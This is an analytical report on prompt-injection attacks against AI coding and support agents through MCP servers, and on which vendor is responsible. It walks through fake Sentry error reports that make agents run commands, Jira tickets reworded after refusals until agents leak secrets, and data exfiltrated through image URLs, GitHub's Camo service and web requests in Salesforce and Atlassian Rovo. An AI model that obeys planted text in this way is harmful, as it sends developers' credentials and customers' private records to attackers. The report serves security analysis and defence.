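Supabase also admits, under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", that its guardrails reduced the risk without eliminating it. These included warnings around query results and experiments with classifiers. The admission fits the engineer's caution in July. The tests showed that weaker models resisted the known attack, but an attacker can try different wording, as Noma did when Copilot refused its first attempt in GitLost. Supabase concluded that guardrails alone are not enough. For customers who run the model as well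 as the database, it also suggested CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data apart from the model that plans the agent's actions.

Listings for the server in other companies' directories also make its intended use less clear. Anthropic's listing for the Supabase plugin suggests asking for "all users created this month", and Webex's directory suggests asking for the "top 10 active customers". These questions are mainly useful with real records. Supabase may not have written either listing, so they are better evidence of how people encounter the server than of what Supabase intended.

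According to Supabase's README for the server, as of July 2026, one of the tools in a group that is on by default merges changes from a development branch into production. Although the tool moves table structures and code and does not copy customers' records, an agent that uses it presumably needs a connection to the production project.

### Documentation and defaults in 2026

Supabase did not change its classification in 2026, but it made its warnings much clearer, giving the explicit warning that Willison had asked for. In documentation from May, Supabase says the server is "only designed for development and testing purposes" and begins its recommendations with "Don't connect to production". It also describes a support-ticket attack almost identical to the one General Analysis demonstrated, and warns that the wrapper around query results is "not foolproof".

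In the same list, Supabase recommends read-only mode for customers who "must connect to real data". It therefore advises against a production connection but allows it.

Read-only mode is recommended and is not on by default. The July README gives a basic server address and three options that a customer can add to it:

| Option | If the customer adds nothing | Supabase's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only mode | The agent can write to the database | Turn it on |
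| Project limit | The agent can reach every project in the account | Choose one project |
| Tool groups | Every group except file storage is available | Enable only what the task needs |

Supabase's suggested setup may have become less cautious. The setup example that Willison quoted in July 2025 was read-only and limited to one project. A year later, the basic address in the README had neither restriction, although another example further down had both. Supabase writes in the README that its dashboard and documentation fill in the options for the customer. In a September 2026 copy of Snap's *Supabase MCP Server*, a Snap-branded version of the documentation, the generated address listed tool groups but had no read-only setting or project limit. Snap's version may differ from Supabase's, but it suggests that the setup page can produce an address without either protection.

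The server's basic address does not limit an agent to one project, which complicates Supabase's intended-use argument. A developer who uses that address to connect an agent for work on a test project might also give it access to the production project in the same account, without ever deciding to. Supabase's advice to choose one project would prevent this if the developer followed it.

Supabase has since taken more control of the server. In the September 2025 post, it called it a misconception that it offered a hosted MCP server, saying that it never had and that developers or other companies ran the software. By May 2026 it was hosting one. When customers ran their own copies, Supabase could only recommend a safer configuration. With a hosted server, it could presumably make new connections read-only for everyone, though this would inconvenience developers who want an agent to create tables.

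Supabase has made uneven progress on the changes it promised in 2025. The PostgREST server is available as a separate package. Finer permissions were still incomplete in May 2026, ten months after the engineer mentioned them. Customers who had to register a client by hand were told to grant it write access to every available scope because the server did not yet support anything narrower. In September 2025, Supabase also announced a "production mode" to lock down riskier behavior around real customer data. The July README does not list it among the server's options, but Supabase described it as a project setting, so it could be elsewhere in the product.

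Branching, which gives a developer a separate copy of a project to experiment on, would most directly help someone who has only a production database. In July 2026 it was still experimental and required a paid plan. A developer who didn't want to pay could run Supabase on their own machine, but the MCP server offered fewer tools there.

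## The position that models and clients must solve it

Supabase can tell its customers to connect an agent to made-up records, but Sentry can't, because it collects error reports from live apps and an agent needs real reports to fix bugs. In June 2026, researchers planted instructions in Sentry's error reports, and coding agents carried them out. Sentry reportedly replied that it could not defend against this, which would leave that to the companies that make models and clients.

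### A fake error report

Apps that use Sentry send it a report when something breaks. A website sends its reports from the visitor's browser, so the page has to contain a key for submitting them, which any visitor can read. Sentry calls this key a DSN and documents it as safe to publish because it lets people submit reports but not read them.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes "agentjacking", in which an outsider uses a fake Sentry error report to make a coding agent run a command. The outsider submits an invented error with the command in a "Resolution" section laid out like Sentry's own advice. When a developer later asks an agent to look into the app's errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server. It mistakes the fake section for real guidance and runs the command with the developer's permissions. Tenet's command ran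 a test package, but a malicious one could have stolen cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other credentials.

Sentry's server played a smaller part in this attack than GitHub's or Supabase's did in the earlier ones. Those servers returned the private data and gave the agent somewhere to write it. Sentry's server supplied only the planted text. The credentials were on the developer's machine, and the client let the agent run a command that could send them out. Limiting the permissions on the agent's Sentry token would have made little difference, since the agent only had to read an error report.

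Tenet gave three figures, which measure different things:

- **2,388 exposed organizations.** These organizations had published keys that would accept a fake report. According to Hyrax's *Agentjacking* (2026), Tenet found them by searching web indexes and public code. The count doesn't show how many had an agent reading their reports.
- **More than 100 agents.** Tenet writes that this many agents acted on injected errors in controlled testing. Hackread's *Agentjacking* likewise reports that assistants at more than 100 organizations ran the test code. But The Hacker News (2026) gives 100 as the number of organizations Tenet tested.
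- **85% success.** The Hacker News describes this as the success rate "against injected errors", without saying how many errors Tenet injected.

If Tenet tested each organization once, the second figure could mean that about 85 of 100 agents acted or that 100 of about 118 did. Tenet's wording fits the latter reading better.

The 85% is also a single rate for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, which calls the organizations "real-world targets". The article doesn't list the models or say whether the clients asked for approval before running commands. Tenet writes that the attack needed nothing from developers beyond their normal workflow, so probably many of the clients didn't ask, or the developers were used to approving commands.

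### What Sentry is reported to have said

On 3 June, Tenet told Sentry about the attack. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry agreed that the problem existed but would not fix the root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". Instead, it began filtering out one string from Tenet's test. An attacker could presumably get past that filter by using different wording.

The quotation comes from Tenet's account of the exchange. *Agentjacking* (2026), a post on a personal blog, noted in mid-June that Sentry had issued no statement of its own. Secondary accounts disagree about the rest of the reply. Hyrax reports that Sentry said model vendors already run middleware (software placed between the model and its tools) against such attacks. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that Sentry called middleware the only defense. A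 post on Daniel Vaughan's website, also titled *Agentjacking* (2026), says Sentry left the root cause to model vendors and agent developers. Only Vaughan's version clearly assigns the fix to anyone, so three words from a private reply can't support a strong conclusion about Sentry's position.

Sentry's security document for its MCP server, which it keeps on GitHub, explains in detail who can connect and which projects a session can reach. In the May 2026 version, which predates the disclosure, the section on prompt injection covers values passed into the tools, such as web addresses, but not the text of error reports that the tools return. The project had published no security advisories at that point.

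By October, Sentry was describing the server as "primarily designed for human-in-the-loop coding agents", agents that a person supervises. This sounds like Supabase's argument from intended use. That argument would make the developer or the client responsible for checking a command before it runs, although the description doesn't require the client to ask for approval.

### Why a service might be unable to defend itself

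Sentry has to accept reports from unknown browsers, and it can't check whether a crash really happened. It also can't safely reject reports that contain commands, because a genuine report about a failed installation may well quote the command that failed. The same text can describe a bug or be an attacker's instruction, depending on who wrote it and why.

The model decides how to treat those words, and the client decides whether the resulting command may run. On this view, they should stop the attack, because no harm occurs until an agent acts on the report. Tenet supports this view in its original post, calling the flaw "a limitation of the models themselves". Invariant Labs had concluded much the same about GitHub a year earlier, when it said the fix belonged in the agent system as a whole.

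In August 2026 Tenet extended the attack to two other services. *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) describes how Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request but records its text in a log, which an agent later reads. In Datadog, a software monitoring service, Tenet planted fake alerts using keys that customers had left public. Tenet calls the three cases "the same shape" rather than "three separate flaws". SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet also says the platforms acknowledge they cannot fix the problem on their end.

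Three vendors with different products had much the same weakness, so it is worth looking at what the cases have in common. In each, an agent read an outsider's text and could act on it. Tenet concludes that "the only place left to catch it is at the agent's runtime", but it sells protection that watches agents as they run. As with Invariant Labs, this commercial interest is a reason to check the conclusion against the details of each case.

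### What Sentry could still do

The argument is strong for Sentry's error collection but weaker for its MCP server. Even if Sentry can't tell a fake error from a real one, it can tell its own advice from submitted text. In Tenet's attack, the server returned the outsider's "Resolution" in a form that looked like Sentry's guidance. Tenet therefore also described an architectural flaw where error collection meets the MCP server. That description fits poorly with Tenet's statement that the limitation belongs to the models.

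Sentry could label submitted text or strip its formatting without judging whether any report is malicious. Like Supabase's wrapper around query results, a label would make the attack harder without preventing it entirely. Tenet found that agents ran its code even when told to ignore untrusted data. This doesn't show that labels are useless, because an agent can hardly follow that instruction if the fake advice looks like Sentry's own.

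Sentry also makes its own agent, Seer. In the August version of the attack, as SC Media describes it, Seer reads the fake report and adopts the outsider's fix as its own finding. The developer's agent accepts that finding and runs the command. If model users and agent developers are responsible for what their agents accept as true, then Sentry has the same responsibility for Seer.

Another reason the Cloudflare case fits the argument less well is that the agent acted through Cloudflare's own MCP server. The agent had permission to change the customer's domain settings and used it to redirect web traffic and email to the attacker. Cloudflare could not have recognized every malicious log entry, but it controlled the tool that made the change. The claim that a service can do nothing is most convincing when the service only supplies text, as Sentry did in the first attack.

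### Cursor, Atlassian and the Jira ticket

Cursor, a client, had already faced a similar report. In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the security company connected Cursor to Jira, Atlassian's ticket tracker. Many companies automatically copy customer emails into Jira, so an outsider can create a ticket by writing to a support address. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) dates the publication to 1 August 2025 and credits the work to Marina Simakov.

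Zenity ran two tests:

1. In the first, a ticket asked the agent to find secrets in the developer's code. The agent refused, citing good security practice. When Zenity reworded the ticket, the agent found a credential. It could then leak it in a comment on the ticket or by requesting a web page that the attacker controlled.
2. In the second, the target was a file of dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the computer. The agent refused several tickets before one worked. Zenity had turned off auto-run mode, in which Cursor executes tool calls without asking, so the agent stopped at the approval prompt with the request ready to send.

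The second test shows how much the client's settings matter. The model had already followed the ticket's instructions, and only the approval prompt could still keep the credentials from the attacker. Zenity says auto-run is common because approving every call is exhausting.

Most of the attack also took place inside Cursor, and Snyk Labs notes that it relied on Cursor's built-in tools. Until Snyk extended its scanner, the scanner looked for dangerous combinations only among the MCP servers a user had installed, so it would have missed this one. Jira supplied the planted text, much as Sentry did, but the agent could also leak the secret through Jira by posting it as a comment.

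Zenity reported the issue to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Three days later, Cursor replied that it was "a known issue" and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data were a serious risk to users. It advised users to review each server before installing it, to use only servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files that the agent should ignore.

Cursor's advice about trusted content is hard to follow. A developer can review the Jira server's code and find nothing wrong with it, because the danger depends on who can create tickets at that company. The developer may not know that emails to the support team become Jira tickets. Following the advice strictly would rule out most ticket systems, and tickets are among the main things people want a coding agent to read.

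Cursor also did not answer Zenity's finding that the agent could still read files outside the project with the External-File Protection setting turned on. If the setting was meant to stop such reads, this looks like a more ordinary flaw than prompt injection. Only Cursor could fix it, and the fix wouldn't require a model that recognizes malicious tickets.

Zenity's disclosure timeline does not mention Atlassian. In a general note to all customers, Atlassian describes the use of MCP clients with its products as "a customer-elected action", says new risks are emerging, and suggests precautions. The note is the nearest thing to an answer, but because it is general, it doesn't show how Atlassian would have classified Zenity's report.

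Atlassian was more directly involved in the attack that Cato Networks published in June 2025, because its own server both supplied the internal data and posted it to the ticket. Cato's researchers still told Infosecurity Magazine (*Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks*) that the risk was "not about a specific vendor". They advised customers to block tool calls that create or edit content, or to set alerts for them.

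### What model developers have accepted

Model developers accept part of this responsibility but do not promise to solve the problem. OpenAI said in late 2025 that prompt injection "is unlikely to ever be fully solved", according to the personal blog post that examined Sentry's reply. That statement supports Sentry's view of where the weakness lies, but it also undermines any plan to wait for better models.

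The developers have acted when planted text got through their own products. Anthropic and Google both paid Guan bounties, and Anthropic also fixed a flaw that Tenet found in Claude Desktop. According to SC Media, a planted document could get data out of the client's network-restricted sandbox because the gateway accepted a token from the attacker's own account. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that Anthropic did not issue a CVE.

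The Claude Desktop flaw was easy to classify because the sandbox was supposed to block the traffic but didn't. Anthropic could therefore repair the gateway without changing how Claude reads documents. Vendors of clients that let agents run commands have made no comparable promise about fake Sentry reports, so Anthropic's fix doesn't show whether the company would accept the Sentry attack as a flaw in Claude Code.

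Tenet may not have told Anthropic about the attacks through logs and error reports, although Claude Code carried out some of them. SC Media reports that Tenet disclosed those attacks to Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry, and mentions only the sandbox flaw being disclosed to Anthropic. If Tenet is right that the models are at fault, it reported the attacks to the companies least able to fix the problem.

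Even a model that became very good at spotting tricks would be limited in what it could decide. Barak Sternberg, Tenet's chief executive, argues in an interview with TechSpective (2026) that an agent reaches the fake fix through its own investigation of the error, so it doesn't treat the fix as an outsider's order, and a warning about external data never seems to apply. Telling a legitimate new software package from a malicious one may also require knowledge of the business that no model developer has.

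### Measured success rates

Published success rates for 2026 run from nearly every attempt to none.

| Test | Client and model | Successful attacks | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenet, June 2026 | Claude Code, Cursor and Codex | 85% | Not stated for the main test |
| Tenet, August 2026, Cloudflare attack | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 9 in 10 | Cloudflare's recommended setup |
| Trajectory Labs for Anthropic, August 2026 | Claude Code with three recent Claude models | 0 of 720 | Auto mode on |

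These results can all be accurate. Tenet developed an attack until it worked, then reported how reliably it worked. Trajectory Labs counted successes over 720 attempts, many of which may have been weaker than Tenet's best. The models and settings probably also differed. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since Tenet sells protection for agents and Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs' test.

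Tenet's August figure may rest on very few runs. If "nine out of 10" means exactly ten attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. Even that rate would be a serious problem for anyone with the same setup.

Older results are of limited use for judging current models. The same blog post cites *Your AI, My Shell*, which studied instructions hidden in coding assistants' configuration files. Attacks on Cursor succeeded 69% of the time with Claude 4 and 77% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from 2025, and the study tested files that users choose to install, whereas users don't choose the error reports they receive.

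### An attacker who can try again

Anthropic's result, zero successes in 720 attempts, is the best in the table, but the true rate could still be above zero. If each attempt had a 0.4% chance of success, all 720 would still fail about 6% of the time. The true rate may be far lower than 0.4%, but the test can't quite rule that rate out.

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The rates below are illustrative, and 0.4% is a cautious reading of Anthropic's result.

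| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

At a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 173 attempts. An attempt counts only when an agent reads the planted text, so submitting 173 reports may not be enough. Many strange errors might also alert the developer.

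The attacker can spread the attempts across many targets instead. If all 2,388 organizations with exposed keys had an agent that read one fake report, about ten agents would run the command at a 0.4% success rate, and two or three would at 0.1%. Many of the organizations probably have no such agent, so this is not a forecast. But a rate that seems low to one developer can still attract an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hit.

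Real attempts are not independent, which could help either side. A model that refuses a ticket will probably refuse an identical copy, so resending it gains little. But attackers can change the wording after each failure, as Zenity did, and they can practice unnoticed on their own copy of the client. Tenet had one AI agent devise an attack against another, and SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that each refusal "revealed the wording it would accept".

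These numbers are also relevant to whether a model can serve as a security boundary. A model developer that cuts attackers' success rate from 85% to 0.4% has made its users much safer, but it still can't tell a customer which requests will get through. If a permission check let through forbidden requests at that lower rate, one in 250, that would be a bug, and the vendor would be expected to find and fix the cause.

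### Each party can point to the next

A weakness of assigning the problem to models and clients is that their makers can pass it on again. Sentry reportedly leaves it to them, but Cursor told users to avoid servers with untrusted content, which returns the problem to services such as Sentry and Jira. The Next Web summarized the result in the heading "Nobody wants to own the fix". OpenAI doubts that anyone will fully solve the problem.

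Atlassian holds the customer responsible whether it supplies the MCP server or the agent that connects to one. When it supplies the server, it describes the use of a client as the customer's choice. For its Rovo agents, the *Rovo out-of-the-box third-party MCP agents usage guidelines* make customers responsible for reviewing the third-party servers those agents use.

Sternberg compares this with the early years of cloud computing, when the industry took a long time to agree which security tasks belonged to the provider and which to the customer. No such agreement exists for agents. Sternberg accepts that Anthropic can't see enough of a company's business to secure every session, and that Sentry can't see what happens to a report after it leaves the server, but does not think this excuses either company.

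Both limits are real, but they don't cover everything the companies control. Sentry can separate its own advice from a stranger's without seeing the session, and Cursor can make a file-protection setting work without understanding a customer's business. A developer who asks an agent about new errors has less to go on than either company, because the developer is asking in order to learn what the reports contain.

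## The position that the vendor shipped a fixable flaw

Even if nobody can stop a model from following planted text, a leak usually also requires a way for the private data to get out, often through a part of the product that the vendor built and can change. This is researchers' best argument for calling these leaks vulnerabilities. Salesforce and GitHub both closed leaks in their own agents in 2025 without first solving prompt injection.

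### The injection and the exit

On this view, a data leak has two steps. In the first, the injection, the model reads an outsider's text and follows instructions in it. In the second, the data the model has collected reaches the outsider through some route, the exit. Vendors can rarely promise to prevent the injection, but the exit is often ordinary software, so a programmer can restrict it with a rule that works no matter how badly an outsider has misled the model.

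Images in a chat window are a common way for data to leak because browsers fetch them automatically. If an agent's answer includes an image whose URL contains a customer's email address, the server that hosts the image receives the email address as soon as the answer appears, even if the user doesn't click on anything.

Willison argues that an agent's ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. He also argues that a defense that stops most attacks is not enough: "In application security, 99% is a failing grade."

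### ForcedLeak

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with a company's customer records. Another Salesforce feature, Web-to-Lead, puts a form on a company's website and saves each entry as a sales lead. In 2025 Noma, the security company that later found GitLost, showed that a visitor could write instructions into this form. When an employee asked the agent about the new lead, the agent collected the email addresses of other leads and put them into the address of an image. Noma named the leak ForcedLeak.

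Salesforce had already tried to block this kind of leak with a Content Security Policy, which tells the browser where it may load images and other content from. But the policy still allowed a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers bought that domain for $5, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The policy therefore did not stop the browser from sending the data there.

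Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, attributes the leak to three weaknesses: poor checks on what entered the agent's context, an overly permissive model, and the gap in the policy. Salesforce's published fixes dealt with the third. The company secured the expired domain again and began enforcing a list of Trusted URLs, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports. According to The Hacker News (2025), Noma reported the leak on 28 July. Enforcement began six weeks later, on 8 September.

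According to PromptArmor, a company that tests AI products for security flaws, Salesforce's web app replaces every web address that is not on the trusted list with a placeholder when it displays an agent's answer. PromptArmor calls this a powerful defense, since several well-known attacks work only if the attacker's address appears in the displayed answer. The app only has to compare each address with a list, without judging whether a lead is malicious or whether the model has been manipulated.

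The fix created work for customers. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* warned administrators that failing to add every outside domain their agents needed could disrupt their service. Salesforce still made the restriction mandatory, whereas Supabase recommends read-only mode and leaves customers to turn it on.

Salesforce imposed a mandatory change on every Agentforce customer within six weeks, which suggests it considered ForcedLeak serious. Noma gave the leak a CVSS score of 9.1 and later raised it to 9.4, but that score reflects only the researchers' judgment, and Salesforce assigned no CVE.

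### CamoLeak

GitHub blocked a similar route for leaking data that summer. Copilot Chat, the assistant built into GitHub's website, answers questions about code. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of Legit Security found that it would follow instructions in comments that GitHub hides from people reading the page. According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, Mayraz extracted cloud credentials and details of unpatched security bugs from private repositories.

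GitHub also restricted where images could come from. It fetches outside images through its own service, Camo, so that readers' browsers don't contact unknown servers directly. Mayraz sent the private text out through Camo itself, using a set of Camo addresses prepared in advance, each standing for one character, which Copilot used to spell out the text. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat on 14 August and blocked this use of Camo.

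In Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, Mayraz scores the flaw at 9.6 and describes an attack that combines prompt injection with a bypass of the Content Security Policy. The bypass makes the leak easy to classify. GitHub had committed to stopping its pages from sending data to arbitrary servers, so getting past that restriction crossed a security boundary by the usual definition. ForcedLeak fits the definition for the same reason.

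CamoLeak would probably not have counted as a vulnerability under the test GitHub now applies to its MCP server, because Copilot read only what its user was entitled to read. GitHub fixed it anyway, probably because it controls the page where Copilot's answers appear and few people need a coding assistant to show them images. By contrast, the Invariant attack leaked data by writing to a public repository, a feature many users want.

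### Cato's support ticket

Atlassian's record is less clear. Cato Networks published its attack on Atlassian's MCP server a few weeks after the server's release in May 2025. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes an attack through Jira Service Management, which lets outsiders file support tickets with a company through a portal. The outsider planted a ticket without connecting to the MCP server. A support engineer, who was connected, had a Claude model process the ticket, and the agent wrote internal data into the ticket.

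Waizel and colleagues also used a search engine to find many such portals. They give no count, and a company can have a public portal without having an agent read the tickets.

In this case, the data leaked through a reply to a customer. A support agent that can't reply is much less useful than a chat assistant that can't show pictures, so Atlassian could not simply remove the feature. It could require confirmation, as Willison suggested, or have the agent write internal notes that the customer can't see unless an employee chooses to share them.

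Atlassian doesn't seem to have answered Cato directly. Willison (2025) could not tell whether it had responded with a fix, and the article in Infosecurity Magazine has no comment from the company. In its general note to customers, Atlassian does not mention Cato, but it warns that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions" and advises customers to require approval before any action that changes data, which includes writing to a ticket. Willison recommends much the same safeguard but wants it in the server rather than left to the customer.

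Waizel and colleagues at Cato don't blame Atlassian or any other single vendor either. They call the weakness a "design flaw" that the industry must treat as critical, but the blocking rules they recommend run in Cato's own product.

### Two leaks from Rovo

Atlassian has more control over Rovo, the AI assistant built into its products, because it runs the assistant and supplies its tools. It therefore can't attribute a leak to a client that the customer chose. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, where companies keep internal documents, and connected services such as Slack and Microsoft 365. In August 2026, two security companies published reports of data leaks through Rovo, and the reports had very different outcomes.

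**RovoBlast.** A link to Rovo could include text for the chat box. When a signed-in user opened the link, Rovo ran the text as though the user had typed it. A malicious link could tell Rovo to find private data and request an image from an address that contained the data. *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker's submission to the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, demonstrates the attack by taking a private key from a Confluence page. The same technique worked on data in Jira, SharePoint and Outlook.

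Atlassian received the report on 4 November 2025. Two months later it rated the flaw P2, the second-highest of Bugcrowd's five levels, and paid $6,000. It deployed a fix on its own servers on 8 July 2026. Varonis, which found the flaw, published *RovoBlast* in August 2026.

PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who finds a guide online, uploads it to Rovo and asks for help organizing Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide makes Rovo add the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to a web address and open it. The website's owner reads the data in the site's logs. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and a user who comes back to the chat sees only the suggested changes to the tickets. The hidden text could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connected service.

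PromptArmor calls this attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) points out that the victim still has to give Rovo the document and make a request, although neither step would seem unusual to them.

PromptArmor reported the leak on 23 May. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number two days later. PromptArmor says it followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, describing Rovo as still vulnerable.

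By then the RovoBlast fix was four weeks old. As of 8 August, The Hacker News had found no confirmation that Atlassian had closed the second leak, and neither report explained whether the July fix affected it. Atlassian does not appear to have publicly given its account since then.

Before August, most of what customers could read about the risk was reassuring. In April, Atlassian Community's *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?*, a forum post by a volunteer, answered no. It said that Rovo treats text in files as data, not commands, and that its AI features cannot bypass a user's permissions. PromptArmor's demonstration contradicts the first claim. The second is consistent with both leaks, because Rovo took only data that the user could already open. The post is not an official statement, and the volunteer advised anyone who needed one to open a support ticket. By June, Atlassian had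 also announced a white paper on Rovo's security, which Atlassian Community says covers how the company detects prompt injection.

### Why the reports ended differently

One explanation is that RovoBlast resembled a kind of bug that web developers have dealt with for decades, in which a link makes a website act for a signed-in user who never meant to ask for anything. The usual remedy is for the website to wait until the user confirms before acting on what came with the link. Atlassian could apply that rule without examining the text, because it only needed to know that the text came from a link. Varonis had found the same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot and published the finding in January 2026.

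A document is different because the user uploads it for Rovo to read. Atlassian has to pass the text to the model, and no simple rule separates a guide's legitimate advice about organizing tickets from an attacker's instructions.

This explanation is plausible, but the Bugcrowd record doesn't fully fit it, because the program was evidently willing to accept a report about misleading a model. loacker listed RovoBlast under "AI Application Security", as a disclosure of sensitive information through prompt injection, and Atlassian still paid. The report also describes using indirect wording to get past the model's guardrails, although Varonis says that most of its tests needed little or no such wording.

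The explanation also covers only how the instructions got in. PromptArmor identified a specific fault in how data gets out, and didn't ask Atlassian to make Rovo immune to malicious documents. Rovo's tool for opening web pages will open an address that the agent has just put together itself. The second fault PromptArmor reported is that this tool stays available when an administrator turns off web search for the whole organization, so the attack still works.

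The second fault resembles the gap that Zenity found in Cursor's file protection. A company that turns off web search could reasonably expect Rovo to stop contacting outside websites. According to The Hacker News, Atlassian's page about the setting doesn't specify whether it covers addresses that Rovo composes. Without waiting for progress in AI, Atlassian could repair the setting if it was meant to cover those addresses, or tell administrators on that page that it doesn't.

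Timing alone may also explain the outcomes. PromptArmor published 74 days after reporting its finding. At the same point in the RovoBlast case, Atlassian had rated and paid for the report but was still almost six months from a fix. The lack of a fix by 5 August is therefore weak evidence that Atlassian had rejected PromptArmor's finding. Atlassian's silence is harder to explain, though it also took two months to rate the RovoBlast report.

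The two reports may not have reached the same people. Atlassian's *Report A Vulnerability* describes both a bounty program on Bugcrowd and support tickets for security concerns. PromptArmor mentions a case number but not Bugcrowd. Atlassian also may not have decided yet how to classify the second leak.

The July fix also illustrates the difference between an entrance and an exit:

| Leak | Way in | Way out | Vendor's known change |
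|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak | Web form | Image from an expired trusted domain | Secured the domain and removed untrusted addresses from answers |
| CamoLeak | Hidden comment | Images through GitHub's own service | Turned off images in Copilot Chat |
| Cato's attack | Support ticket | Reply on the ticket | None announced |
| RovoBlast | Link | Web request containing private data | Stopped links from running prompts |
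| PromptArmor's Rovo leak | Uploaded document | Web request containing private data | None confirmed as of 8 August 2026 |

Salesforce and GitHub blocked the route by which data leaked. According to loacker, Atlassian instead blocked the route by which an attacker's instructions reached Rovo, and PromptArmor's later attack sent data out in much the same way as the one loacker reported. If Atlassian had stopped Rovo from sending private data in web addresses, that change might have blocked both attacks, though the two reports don't establish that Rovo used the same tool in each.

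RovoBlast also shows that not every vendor applies a test like GitHub's token rule. Rovo stayed within its user's permissions throughout, but Atlassian still paid $6,000.

### Coding errors in a community server

Two flaws in another Atlassian server show what an undisputed vulnerability looks like. Volunteers maintain `mcp-atlassian`, an open-source MCP server for Jira and Confluence that runs on the user's own machine. It is not an official integration, but it had more than four million downloads when Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* disclosed the flaws in early 2026:

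- **CVE-2026-27825**, with a score of 9.1, was in the tool that downloads attachments. The tool saved a file wherever the request told it to, including places where the computer would later run it as a program. NVD's *CVE-2026-27825 Detail* classifies this as path traversal, a standard category of coding error.
- **CVE-2026-27826**, with a score of 8.2, let a request choose which web address the server would contact. NVD's *CVE-2026-27826 Detail* notes that the attacker didn't need to log in and that the error lay outside the tools that agents call.

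Together, the flaws let anyone on the same network take over a machine that ran the server in its network mode. The attacker didn't have to mislead a model. Pluto reported both flaws privately on 19 February, and the maintainer fixed them five days later in version 0.17.0.

The maintainer could act quickly because the correct behavior doesn't depend on the conversation. An attachment belongs in the download folder whether the user, the model or an attacker asked for it, so the server can check the location and refuse any other. Atlassian's server could not apply such a simple check to Cato's ticket, because a reply might be a helpful answer or a leak depending on what it contained and who was entitled to see it.

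An ordinary bug can still be exploited through prompt injection. In July 2026 the project issued an advisory about its upload tool, which would read any file the server could open. GitLab's *GHSA-g5r6-gv6m-f5jv* (2026) lists an agent under prompt injection as one way to exploit it. In that case the attacker reaches the flaw through the model, but the flaw is still a missing check in the server.

The upload tool had been working as documented. Pluto Security had pointed out months earlier that the instructions told users to supply the full path of a file, which could be anywhere on the machine. The project eventually treated this behavior as a vulnerability. The example shows that behavior a vendor accurately describes as expected can still be a mistake.

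### Does closing the exit fix the vulnerability?

The main objection to this position is that closing an exit stops one leak but leaves the agent as easy to mislead as before. Varonis itself writes that "blocking one exit does not eliminate the risk." It divides these attacks into three stages, Enter, Evade and Escape, and says attackers will look for another trusted route if one closes. In another leak, which Varonis calls SearchLeak, the assistant had no internet access, but data still escaped through trusted services and the behavior of the user's browser.

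ForcedLeak and CamoLeak also support the objection. Salesforce and GitHub had both restricted images before researchers found the leaks, and in each case the data left through something the vendor trusted. Salesforce's new defense is another list of trusted sites, which can fail if a listed domain expires again or an administrator adds a site where outsiders can read what the agent sends. GitHub's fix is stronger in this respect because Copilot Chat no longer displays images at all, so there is no list of image sources to maintain.

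Neither fix covers everything a misled agent can do. In Legit Security's tests, Mayraz could also make Copilot recommend malicious code or links to other users, and turning off images would not prevent that. Waizel and colleagues describe, but didn't demonstrate, an attack in which a planted request makes an agent add a comment to every open Jira ticket. The comment links to a fake Confluence page that infects the computer of anyone who opens it. This attack can cause harm without any private data leaving through the agent. Agentforce had another reported leak, PipeLeak, in 2026, despite the enforcement of Trusted URLs.

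But the objection would also apply to many ordinary bugs. The first fix for CVE-2026-27826 was incomplete. According to GitLab's *GHSA-489g-7rxv-6c8q* (2026), the server looked up a web address once to check it and again to connect, and an attacker could change the answer in between. The project closed this gap in version 0.22.0. Nobody concluded from the second flaw that the first hadn't been a vulnerability, or that the maintainer should have left it unfixed. An incomplete fix is a reason to keep working on the product and doesn't show that the original report was invalid.

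An agent's vendor still has more work to do than the maintainer of `mcp-atlassian`, who can write a complete rule about which addresses the server may contact and test whether the code follows it. An agent can leak data through any permitted action whose result an outsider can see, and each new tool may add another. The vendor would have to review the whole set of actions whenever it connected the agent to something new.

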